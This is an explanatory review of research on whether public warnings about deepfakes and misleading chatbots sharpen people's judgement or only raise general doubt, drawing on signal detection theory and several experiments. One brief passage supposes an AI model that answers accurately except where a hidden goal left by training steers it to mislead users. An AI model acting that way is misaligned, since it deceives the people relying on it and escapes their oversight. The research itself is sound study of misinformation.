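# Public warnings about deceptive AI: do they sharpen trust or make people distrust everything?

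## What a warning can change, and how to tell better judgement from general distrust

Public warnings about deceptive AI are messages in which a government body, newsroom, platform or AI developer tells people that AI can mislead them. Some concern criminals and propagandists who use AI to fake voices, video or news. Others concern chatbots that give their own users wrong or slanted answers. The warnings are meant to help the public believe fewer falsehoods, but they could also make people believe less of what is true, and this could go unnoticed. A person who hears often enough that anything might be fake may come to doubt genuine news and sound advice as readily as fabrications. Researchers in psychology, communication and human–computer interaction have run experiments on both outcomes, and much of their disagreement is about how to tell better judgement from general distrust.

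Recent warnings differ in what they offer the reader. In July 2026 the FBI warned of AI-generated videos in which a senior FBI leader appeared to urge fraud victims to file a complaint online. Scammers had copied the website of the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) to collect personal details, and the videos promoted the copy. The FBI's notice includes facts that anyone can use: the real address ends in .gov, and IC3 never contacts individuals by phone, email or social media. The FBI also gives looser advice, such as to be wary of content that arouses strong emotion and to look for distorted hands or wrong shadows, while admitting that AI-generated content is often hard to identify.

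Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority advised voters not to let chatbots decide their vote. It had given four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat) 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice (Euronews, 2025). The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that the top match was one of two parties, PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot.

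In January 2026 the patient safety organization ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first in its yearly list of dangers in medical technology. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes a chatbot that wrongly approved placing an electrosurgical electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, which would have put the patient at risk of burns. ECRI advises learning the tools' limitations and always verifying a chatbot's answer with a knowledgeable source.

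### Fakes made with AI, and assistants that mislead

The FBI was warning about people who use AI as a tool to deceive. The recipient has to judge whether a single recording or message is what it appears to be. It often comes from a stranger, so there is no track record to go on.

ECRI and the Dutch authority warned about assistants that mislead their users. An assistant can do this through simple error, as with the electrode, or through persuasion, when its operator has set it up to push users towards a view or a purchase. It could also mislead users because training has left it with a goal that they don't know about and that its answers serve.

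Ignoring a strange video usually does little harm, but someone who consults an assistant every day and gets mostly good answers loses a lot by rejecting all of them. A track record helps people judge an assistant that errs at random. It helps much less with one that has a hidden aim, since its answers may be accurate on every topic except the few that affect that aim.

### Trust that follows reliability

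Engineers faced this problem with autopilots and factory controllers long before chatbots. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review from the University of Iowa, is the usual starting point. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, whether the person actually uses the machine or follows its advice. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since an operator may trust a device and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A questionnaire about trust in AI therefore cannot replace a record of which advice people took.

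In Lee and See's model, calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty showed overtrust when they did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Some paper mill operators showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefits the machines might have brought. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the reliability of a source or system. Appropriate reliance, the corresponding behaviour, means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

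Lee and See add two properties that matter for warnings. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function of a system rather than to the whole, as when someone relies on a chatbot to shorten a letter but not to place an electrode. If users trust a chatbot too much, a warning that makes them trust it a little less for every task improves their calibration on average. But it doesn't improve their resolution, so they are no better at knowing which answers to reject.

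Measuring calibration therefore requires a record of the system's performance as well as people's ratings. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI system's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions, and compared the ratings with the system's performance on those cases. They tested five introductions to the system. Only one reliably affected case-by-case calibration. It disclosed that small changes to a photograph, such as rotation or blurring, could greatly alter the prediction. Practice alone did not improve calibration over the 15 cases, unsurprisingly, because participants were not told which predictions were correct.

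People's own accounts of their trust are harder to interpret. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that chatbots sometimes produce. Among those who used chatbots, 49% reported no change in trust, 20% a small drop and 31% a large one. Ryser and colleagues interpret the results as people adjusting their trust to the context rather than distrusting chatbots in general. Some individual answers fit that interpretation less well. One participant trusted ChatGPT fully when a mistake would not matter and 70–80% when it would, which is a response to the stakes more than to the system's reliability. Another, apparently unaware of hallucinations until the survey showed an example, wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes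 me feel insecure".

### Doubting items and distrusting sources

That last remark is close to both generalized scepticism and cynicism, which people often confuse. Generalized scepticism means believing all items less, including true ones, without getting better at telling true from false. Cynicism is a broader attitude that sources or institutions cannot be trusted, or that nobody can know the truth.

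Research on news media similarly separates scepticism from cynicism. *Constructive Skepticism, Dysfunctional Cynicism?* (Quiring, Ziegele and colleagues, 2021) describes scepticism as criticism of the media's performance, such as the view that they sometimes exaggerate, and cynicism as wholesale rejection based on assumed bad motives, such as the view that they conspire with politicians to manipulate the public. In its survey of a representative German sample, people high in scepticism trusted the media more, and people high in cynicism trusted them less. These correlations cannot show that teaching scepticism would raise trust, but they are evidence against treating every critical attitude as a step towards cynicism. *Media Cynicism, Media Skepticism and Automatic Media Trust* (2025) adds that sceptics consume more news, from more varied sources, and judge the media independently of their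 own politics, whereas cynics judge on partisan grounds.

When people in an experiment rate true headlines as less believable, this shows scepticism about those headlines but is not enough to show cynicism, which needs its own questions and probably a longer follow-up. Warnings about an assistant's hidden aims need particular care because they concern motives, and in Quiring and colleagues' account, cynics differ from critics in assuming bad motives.

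### Hits, false alarms and a worked example

To tell better judgement from general doubt, researchers use signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception that applies to any task in which people sort two kinds of thing into two categories. Counting correct answers is not enough to do this. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* (2026) points out that on a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, a person who believes everything will get the same score as a person who disbelieves everything.

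When a person judges whether a news item is true or false, four outcomes are possible. A false item counts as a hit if the person calls it false and a miss if they believe it. A true item counts as a false alarm if the person calls it false. In the fourth outcome, the person believes a true item.

Now imagine that every item leaves an impression of how suspicious it is. False items leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, since some fakes look ordinary and some genuine reports look odd. The person sets a cut-off somewhere on this scale and calls everything beyond it false. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average false item and the average true item, in standard deviations. The response threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate and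 the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(20%) is −0.84. With these signs, a lower c means that a person calls items false more readily. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng use the opposite convention in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, where the threshold is for accepting information, so a higher threshold means more doubt.

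A hypothetical group of readers, before any warning, calls 50% of false items and 20% of true items false. Their d′ is 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84, and their c is 0.42. Some then read Warning A and others read Warning B. The lower rows of the table apply the same rates to a feed of 1,000 items, 50 of them false.

| | Before | After Warning A | After Warning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 70% | 70% |
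| False-alarm rate | 20% | 20% | 37.5% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.84 | 1.37 | 0.84 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.42 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| Fakes believed | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| True items doubted | 190 | 190 | 356 |
| Total errors | 215 | 205 | 371 |

Both warnings help readers catch the same fakes, so they would look equally effective in a study that showed participants only fakes. But only Warning A improves readers' judgement. After Warning B, readers separate true from false exactly as well as before, but they are more willing to call any item false, so they catch ten more fakes and doubt 166 more true items. Of the items readers call false, 12% really are false before either warning, about 9% after Warning B and 16% after Warning A.

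Gawronski and colleagues note that people tend to accept information that suits their views more readily than information that does not, a habit known as myside bias. A warning could give people a new reason to reject news they dislike without changing their overall discrimination or average threshold. Detecting this requires a test with true and false items on both sides of a dispute, which many studies of warnings lack.

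### Why the bare news that fakes exist is not enough

If a warning covers only the fact that fakes exist, readers learn something about the world in general but nothing about the item in front of them. If half of all celebrity videos were fake, readers would have good reason to doubt celebrity videos, but knowing this would not help them pick out the fake ones. In signal detection terms, the two bell curves stay where they are and the reader can only move the cut-off. The result is Warning B or a milder version of it.

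A warning might still improve judgement by making people look harder and so get more out of cues they already know, but greater caution does not automatically have this effect. In research that Gawronski and colleagues summarize, American partisans were much more reluctant to share political news than to judge it true, yet their sharing decisions separated true from false no better than chance. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) found something similar with AI-generated text: people more familiar with fake news were somewhat more suspicious (a correlation of 0.20), but familiarity was almost unrelated to accuracy.

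A usable cue, by contrast, changes how suspicious particular items seem. If a reader learns that IC3 never contacts individuals, a Facebook message from "IC3" will seem much more suspicious, while genuine messages from other senders will seem no more suspicious than before. Feedback works in the same way, because people who find out which of their judgements were wrong can learn which features are associated with falsehood and which merely look bad.

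*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that brief tips about specific visual flaws helped people detect AI-made images without making them more doubtful of real ones. In earlier research, repeated training on such flaws led people to call more images synthetic, both real and AI-made, probably because the training included no real images. Tips like these also become outdated as image generators improve and stop producing flaws such as malformed hands.

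Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the best recent test for written claims in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They used 214,646 fact-checked claims to identify persuasion techniques common in false ones. In an experiment with 749 US adults, one group read a briefing on these techniques, with a reminder that a persuasive technique does not prove a claim false. This group rated false claims 0.23 points less believable on a seven-point scale than people who read no briefing. Average belief in true claims was practically identical in every group, at 5.08 to 5.09. A simple prompt to think about accuracy, which gives readers no new cue, brought no detectable gain.

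The effect in people was small, and it was clearest for claims on topics they found unfamiliar. The reminder may matter more than it seems to. When Guo and colleagues gave a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the techniques without the reminder, its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its ratings of false claims did not fall. They did not detect that drop in ratings of true claims in people. Researchers disagree about whether prebunking games and videos, which also teach manipulation techniques, help people tell true claims from false ones or only raise doubt.

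The same reasoning applies to wrong advice from AI assistants as to false news. A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does not show which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews research in which this kind of notice did not change how people used diagnostic advice.

### When more doubt is the right response

Moving the cut-off is sometimes right. How far people should move it depends on the share of items that are false (the base rate) and on how much harm each kind of error does.

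In the worked example, Warning B raises the total number of errors because true items outnumber false ones by 19 to 1. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, it would lower the total if more than about 47% of the feed were false. Whether the warning is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At 5% fakes, Warning B is worth having only if believing a fake does more than about 17 times as much harm as doubting a true item. That is a reasonable assumption for a phone call asking for a bank transfer, but not for celebrity gossip.

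How much doubt is appropriate depends on how common fakes are among the particular kind of message. Boston Police Department's *BPD Community Alert*, which passes on an FBI warning about fake texts and AI voices, advises people not to assume that a message from a senior US official is authentic. That doubt may well be justified, because most people never get a genuine text from a senior official, so fakes may be the majority of those they receive. If the FBI's account of its own practice is right, all messages claiming to come from IC3 are fake, and complete disbelief is correct. The danger is that people will apply a level of doubt that suits one narrow class of messages to things the warning was not about. Gawronski and colleagues accept that a warning can do good by making people more reluctant to believe when they are too ready to do so, provided it never makes them worse at separating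 true from false.

In ordinary life, people are usually right to believe what they are told. A reader who believed all 1,000 items in the example would make only 50 errors, fewer than any group in the table. Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, holds that people presume others are honest, usually without considering the alternative, until something triggers suspicion. This presumption lets some lies through, but it serves people well on the whole because most communication is honest. A public warning is a trigger for suspicion, and on this view a very general one could disrupt a habit that was mostly working.

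Guo and colleagues note that in experiments on news, people doubt true items more than they believe false ones, which fits poorly with the theory that people default to truth. One explanation is that these experiments ask people to rate whether items are true, and the question itself makes them suspicious. If so, the comparison group in a typical study is already suspicious, and a warning that adds little doubt in the laboratory could have a larger effect on someone scrolling through a feed at home. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to treat a small laboratory effect as proof of a small effect in daily life.

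### Why two measures of good judgement can disagree

Many studies report discernment instead of d′. Discernment is average belief in true items minus average belief in false ones. It is easy to compute and explain, and it often changes in the same direction as discrimination. But Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke argue in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that it also depends on the response threshold.

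In the worked example, readers believe 80% of true items and 50% of false ones before any warning, so discernment, the gap between the two, is 30 percentage points. After Warning B they believe 62.5% and 30%, and the gap grows to 32.5 points. Suppose a stronger version of Warning B raised the hit rate to 90% with d′ still at 0.84. Readers would then believe only 10% of false items, but also only 33% of true ones, and the gap would shrink to 23 points. Discernment rises and then falls as readers become more doubtful, although their ability, measured by d′, is the same in all three cases.

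When people rate items on a scale, researchers can avoid much of the problem by looking only at how each person ranks the items. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. In the worked example, AUC would be about 72% before the warning and after Warning B, and 83% after Warning A.

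Guo and colleagues found that the briefing widened the average gap between human participants' ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .39), while AUC rose from 76% to 80% (p = .047). The two results differ partly because they corrected only the first p-value for multiple comparisons, so the AUC result is weaker than it looks. The two measures differed more clearly when the language model GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Adding the reminder to the list of techniques widened the gap from 1.61 to 2.06 points, but AUC stayed at about 0.81 to 0.82, so the model moved its ratings further apart without ranking the claims any better.

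## A deepfake warning above a political video

A deepfake is a realistic video, recording or image made with AI that shows someone saying or doing something they did not. In theory, a warning that only says deepfakes exist can make people more suspicious but cannot help them identify fakes. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested such a warning on Americans in two online experiments in the spring and autumn of 2020.

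Earlier experiments had found political deepfakes to be no more persuasive than other misinformation, yet news coverage of them was extensive and mostly alarming. The researchers therefore had reason to worry that a warning could do more harm than the fakes. They placed their warning directly above a video clip. Under the word "WARNING", viewers read that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, and that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. Viewers were not told that the clip was fake or how to tell if it was.

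### An invented politician and Mitt Romney

In Study 1, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the original video and half saw a deepfake of it. Ternovski and colleagues made the deepfake by training face-swapping software on other footage of the same actor and laying the resulting digital face over his own, so both versions showed the same man making the same speech. Half of each group saw the warning. The researchers asked whether a computer had faked the video only at the very end of the survey, because asking earlier might have planted the idea. People answered on a seven-point scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

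The warning raised the average rating of the deepfake by 0.5 points, from −0.4 to 0.1, and that of the real video by 0.73 points.

Viewers in Study 1 had never heard of the politician, so they had little reason to find his views out of character. Study 2 used a real politician, Mitt Romney. Its 1,925 participants all knew he was a Republican, and all watched a genuine clip from a 2002 debate in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose. Ternovski and colleagues chose this clip because few people knew of the promise and it was unusual for a Republican, so viewers might reasonably suspect a fake. For ethical reasons they made no deepfake of Romney, so Study 2 can show how the warning affects belief in a genuine clip, but not whether it helps viewers detect a fake. The average rating rose by 0.26 points.

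| "This video is a deepfake" | Study 1 deepfake, no warning | Study 1 deepfake, warning | Romney clip, no warning | Romney clip, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 43.7% | 25.7% | 29.9% | 24.8% |
| Neither | 32.1% | 38.9% | 45.9% | 40.6% |
| Agree | 24.2% | 35.4% | 24.2% | 34.6% |

The warning also affected what people learned about Romney. When the survey asked whether he had ever supported women's access to abortion, the share answering "true" was 14.1 percentage points lower among people who had seen the warning, even though they had just watched him say it. The effect was smaller on an open question that asked for three facts about Romney. Warned participants mentioned abortion as often as the others, but the share who described him as pro-choice was 3.1 points lower. These answers are stronger evidence of harm than the ratings of the clip, because they show that some voters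 ended up with a less accurate picture of a real politician's record.

### What the missing interaction shows

In Study 1, suspicion rose with the warning by 0.23 points less for the deepfake than for the real video, but this difference, called an interaction, was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). If the warning had sharpened judgement, suspicion should have risen more for the deepfake.

The warning may have affected the two videos differently even though the interaction was not significant. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval ranging from an improvement in judgement of about 0.1 points to a decline of almost 0.6 points. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with more than a slight improvement, but the warning may have made judgement worse.

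Study 1 also provides little evidence about fakes that are easier to spot. Even without a warning, viewers could not tell the deepfake from the original. This is unsurprising, since both show the same man giving the same speech, and even a more careful viewer would have found almost no flaws. With a clumsier fake, the same warning might have led people to look for flaws and notice them. Study 1 does show that when people can't tell a fake from the original, a general warning makes them suspicious of the original too.

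### How far the doubt went

Ternovski and colleagues write that the warning led people to disbelieve any political video they saw in the experiment, but "disbelieve" is a strong word for answers that stayed close to the middle of the scale. After the warning, the deepfake's average rating was 0.1, where 0 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing that it was fake. About 65% of warned viewers did not call the deepfake fake, and the figure was also about 65% for the genuine Romney clip. But the warning did more than make people unsure. In the Romney study, the neutral group shrank, and roughly one viewer in ten moved to calling the genuine clip fake.

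Each person saw only one political video, with the warning right above it. A viewer could reasonably take a warning placed there as a hint that the clip might be fake. Someone who hears about deepfakes on the morning news and sees a politician's speech that evening gets no such hint. The main results don't test whether doubt spreads to videos with no warning attached, as it would if people had come to distrust everything.

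Ternovski and colleagues also did not measure how long the effect lasts. They note that more time usually passes between a warning and a video in ordinary life, which might weaken the effect, but that people also hear such warnings repeatedly, which might strengthen it. Hameleers and Marquart (2023) found that calling an authentic political video misinformation or disinformation lowered its credibility for three days. However, an accusation against one particular video may well be easier to remember than a general warning.

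People also dropped out of Study 1 unevenly. Of those assigned to the real video without a warning, 4.9% did not finish, against 1.8% in the other three groups combined. If the people who left would have answered differently from those who stayed, the comparison is biased. Ternovski and colleagues calculated how large the bias could be if the missing people had all given the most extreme answers possible. On a scale six points wide, losing 4.9% of a group can shift its average by less than 0.3 points. That is too little to explain the 0.73-point effect on the real video, but enough to explain the gap between 0.73 and 0.5. In Study 2, the dropout rates did not differ significantly.

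Ternovski and colleagues claim less than their paper's title might suggest. They warn against concluding that all information about deepfakes makes people doubt real videos. They tested the alarming kind that often appears in the press, and suggest that training people to spot deepfakes might work better. They also caution that Romney, who had criticised Donald Trump, was not a typical Republican, and that their participants were not a random sample of Americans.

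### Finding one fake among five

A stronger warning tells people that at least one of the videos they will see is definitely fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed videos to about 1,080 UK residents and gave some of them this warning. Everyone first watched a minute of an interview with Tom Cruise, to get used to his face and voice, and then five short clips. One group saw only genuine clips, while the other two saw a well-made deepfake by the visual effects artist Chris Ume as the fourth clip.

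Without a warning, 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake reported noticing something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine clips. The clip that people in both groups most often found odd was genuine.

People who had heard of deepfakes before the experiment were 11.6 points more likely to report something odd, but Lewis and colleagues did not detect a larger gap when a deepfake was present. Younger people were also more suspicious without being detectably better at noticing the fake. These are correlations, and people who already know about deepfakes may differ from others in many ways. Still, the pattern of more suspicion without better detection resembles the one in Ternovski's first study.

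The third group learned that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake and picked the clips they thought were fake. Only 21.6% chose the deepfake and nothing else. This strict measure makes their performance look worse than it was, because anyone who picked the deepfake and one genuine clip counted as wrong. Lewis and colleagues point out that a person who judges each clip correctly 65% of the time would get all five right in only about 12% of attempts. Among those who chose a single clip, 39.3% chose the right one, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

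Another 45% picked more than one clip, and so called at least one genuine video a deepfake. Lewis and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that warnings spread suspicion to authentic content. The experiment cannot establish this, because the unwarned groups said only whether anything was out of the ordinary, and nobody knows how many genuine clips they would have called deepfakes. The wording "at least one" also encouraged people to look for several. A fair comparison would be hard to arrange, since asking people which videos are fake also warns them that some are.

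### When people know a video is fake and it still influences them

The experiments described so far concern people who doubt too much. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, studied the opposite problem, in which people learn that a video is fake but still use it as evidence. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect and have often observed it with written misinformation.

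In the first of three experiments, 175 Americans read about a fictional local official. Some then saw a notice that the next video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake", followed by a one-minute deepfake in which the official, apparently on a hidden camera in a bar, admits taking a bribe. The others saw a real version in which the noise of a slot machine covered the confession. Participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". The average was 0.87 among those who saw the flagged deepfake and −0.40 among those who did not hear the confession. Of the 75 people who saw the notice, 52 agreed that the video was fake. Those 52 also averaged 0.87, and 28 of them gave what the official says in the video as the reason for their verdict.

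The second experiment, with 275 people, comes closest to Ternovski's design. It used a real and a deepfaked confession, each with no warning, a generic warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that the video was a deepfake. The table gives the average ratings on the same seven-point scale.

| | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt, deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
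| Guilt, real video | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| "It is a deepfake", deepfake | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1.88 |
| "It is a deepfake", real video | 0.33 | −0.18 | 0.97 |

The generic warning did not make people more likely to call either video a deepfake, which differs from what Ternovski and colleagues found. Each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed effects as small as theirs. But the warning did lower ratings of guilt for both videos. People apparently gave the confession less weight without deciding it was fake, which a study that asked only about authenticity would have missed.

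Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that platforms should not use generic warnings, to avoid feeding cynicism about video. Their figures give only limited support for this. The generic warning lowered guilt ratings by 1.41 points for the deepfake and by 0.69 for the real video. The two confessions had been equally convincing without a warning, so the larger drop for the deepfake could mean that the warning improved judgement. It could also be chance, because the interaction between video and warning was not significant (p = 0.25). The groups were too small to show whether the generic warning helped people tell the videos apart or only made them doubt both confessions.

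In the third experiment, 223 people in the UK watched a deepfake of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Thirty people who had received the specific warning accepted that the video was fake, but half of them still relied on it to conclude that she had eaten meat. Every group heard the confession, so this result is harder to interpret than the one from the bar experiment.

All three experiments share a weakness that Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. The official doesn't exist, so participants had to imagine a world in which he is real and the video of him is fake. Some may have followed the story, much as filmgoers consider a character guilty even though they know an actor is playing him. The participants' written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but that does not rule it out.

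Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, repeated the basic finding with far more people, 1,250 in each of two experiments. In their deepfake, a supposed witness accuses a local politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning reduced the accusation's effect on ratings of his guilt, but people who had seen the warning still thought him guiltier than did people who had never seen the video. Some of this remaining influence may be reasonable. The warning described the content only as "likely to be false", and a person who hears an accusation that is probably false may still be more suspicious than someone who, like the comparison group, has heard none.

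The second of these experiments also found a possible spillover. A separate voiceover introduced the witness before her interview, and people who had seen the deepfake warning rated this voiceover as less reliable, although the warning concerned the video as a whole and did not single it out. Spearing and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. Because the voiceover was part of the flagged video, doubting it was not unreasonable, and the result provides little evidence about whether warnings affect trust in unrelated news.

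### Damage to a politician's reputation

Continued influence also appears when the politicians are real. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands over a week in 2021. According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, the American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the US Capitol, and the Dutch one showed the Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Viewers found both much less believable than genuine speeches but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards, especially if they had previously supported them.

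Some participants read tips on questioning news sources before the video, but the tips had almost no measurable effect. Others read a fact-check afterwards, which made them believe the video even less but did not restore the politician's reputation. However, Petrova reports that most of the damage had faded on its own by the end of the week.

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), an experiment with 2,085 people, found fact-checks to be much more useful. Its fake videos implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos did substantial damage whether or not they were made with AI, but a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it. The type of correction may partly explain why the results differed. The corrections for the Pelosi and Buma videos rebutted the statements point by point, which helps a politician less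 than showing that they never made the statements. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different politicians and accusations. Either way, a drop in belief alone doesn't show that a warning or correction has protected the person in the video.

### What better fakes change

Ternovski's deepfake required a trained model and footage of the actor. Today a written description is enough to produce a convincing clip. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 Americans silent clips of everyday scenes in November 2025. Half the clips were real, and half came from the video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. People judged 62.5% of the clips correctly (d′ = 0.66), with no overall bias towards calling them real or AI-made. They recognised only about 63% of the real clips as real.

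How well people recognise synthetic video depends heavily on how it was made. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) had 87 people judge 36 silent clips. Participants recognised 79% of clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from text alone. They correctly identified 64% of real footage, but only about 48% of real nature scenes. The paper describes a general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic, but its percentages imply that viewers answered "AI-generated" slightly less than half the time, when half of the clips were AI-generated.

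People also struggle to recognise AI-made footage of wars and disasters, where a mistake could matter more. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave video generators the first frame of real crisis footage and had them generate a continuation. Human reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from openly available generators as AI-made, 52.9% of those from closed commercial ones, and only 40.7% of those from one commercial model, Seedance 2.0.

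Viewers in Ternovski's study could not tell the deepfake from the original, so better fakes do not overturn its result. They make it more common for viewers to be unable to tell the difference. As fakes show fewer visible flaws, a warning that prompts people to look harder will achieve less. Many viewers also overestimate how well they can spot fakes. In the study by Xue and colleagues, the least accurate quarter of participants expected to get 59% of their answers right but got 45%, which is worse than guessing.

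The growing number of fakes strengthens the case for some extra doubt. Political deepfakes were rare in 2020, so a warning that made people suspicious of all political video mostly deprived them of true information. If viewers made errors at the rates Xue and colleagues found, and one in twenty clips in their feed were AI-made, about 92% of the clips they called AI-made would be real. At the same error rates, the figure would be about 37% if half of the feed were AI-made.

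The size of the warning's effect may also have changed. Only about 36% of Lewis's comparison group had heard of deepfakes beforehand. Viewers who already know that deepfakes exist learn less from a warning, so it might now raise less suspicion than it did in 2020. It could also raise more suspicion, by reminding people of a danger they now take more seriously. Ternovski's figures are therefore a poor guide to how strongly people would react to the same warning today.

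A warned viewer at home can also check whether a video is real, which these experiments did not examine. Anyone who doubts that Romney ever defended abortion rights can search for the debate and find that he did. As fakes become harder to recognise by eye, the value of a warning depends increasingly on how many people check the clip rather than simply dismiss it.

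## News coverage, literacy tips and an explainer video about generative AI

Most people encounter warnings about fakes in news reports on misinformation, platforms' lists of tips or short explainers on what AI can do, rather than directly above a suspicious video. Later, they come across news that none of these mentioned. If the earlier warning lowers their belief in that news, this effect, called a spillover, could affect belief in far more true information than the notice that Ternovski and colleagues attached to a single clip.

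### Fact-checks, tips and news reports in three countries

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) looked for spillover effects of misinformation interventions among 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in the autumn of 2022. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, which contained a fact-check, literacy tips or a news report about misinformation in general. They then rated three true statements and two invented ones from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

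Hoes and colleagues tested each type of message in its usual form and in a revised form that they hoped would do less harm. The usual fact-check names the politician or outlet behind a false claim, while the revised one concentrates on the claim itself. The usual tips explain how to spot fake news, and the revised tips explain how to spot partisan bias. The usual news report describes the threat of misinformation, and the revised report adds that misinformation is not widespread. A control group saw none of these messages.

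The table shows how far average belief changed relative to the control group, in points on the four-point scale. A dash marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| | US, false claims | US, true claims | Poland, false claims | Poland, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check, usual | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check, revised | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips, usual | −0.14 | – | – | – |
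| Tips, revised | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| News report, usual | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
| News report, revised | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

Among Americans, fact-checks lowered belief in false claims at least three times as much as belief in true ones. The usual news report lowered both by almost the same amount. In Poland, both news reports reduced belief in true claims and had no detectable effect on belief in false ones. This is roughly what signal detection theory predicts, since a fact-check, unlike a general report, concerns a particular claim.

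The claim in the paper's abstract that "all interventions successfully reduce belief in false information" overstates its results. Belief in false claims fell significantly in seven of the twelve comparisons in the table and in none of the six in Hong Kong. Hoes and colleagues expected the usual tips on spotting fake news to make people more doubtful, but these were the only messages with no significant effect on belief in true claims in either country. The revised tips, on bias, lowered belief in true claims in both countries, though the US effect was barely significant, and did not detectably lower belief in false ones.

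Only the two fact-checks improved discernment, and only in the US. The usual news report reduced it in Poland. For the other messages, the data were too imprecise to show whether discernment changed.

The Polish results deserve less weight than the American ones. The paper reports that Poles' average belief in false claims was 1.26 on a scale from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of 1.11. This is impossible, because the standard deviation for that average cannot exceed about 0.84. Either some answers were coded outside the scale or the paper misreports the figures. Skipped questions may have been counted as zero, in which case a message that made people skip more questions could appear to have changed their beliefs.

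In Hong Kong, the effects were mostly in the same direction but were not significant. Hoes and colleagues suggest that the sample's younger age may be one reason. Only 9% were 55 or older, compared with about a third in the other two countries, and younger people may already have seen many such messages.

Hoes and colleagues found that the revised messages did no better overall, with almost no significant differences between each usual message and its revision. More than a third of participants failed a question about what their message had contained, so many may not have noticed what was special about it, but the results were the same among people who answered correctly. A supplementary Bayesian analysis gave some support for a difference between the versions, so the experiment does not rule out that better wording helps.

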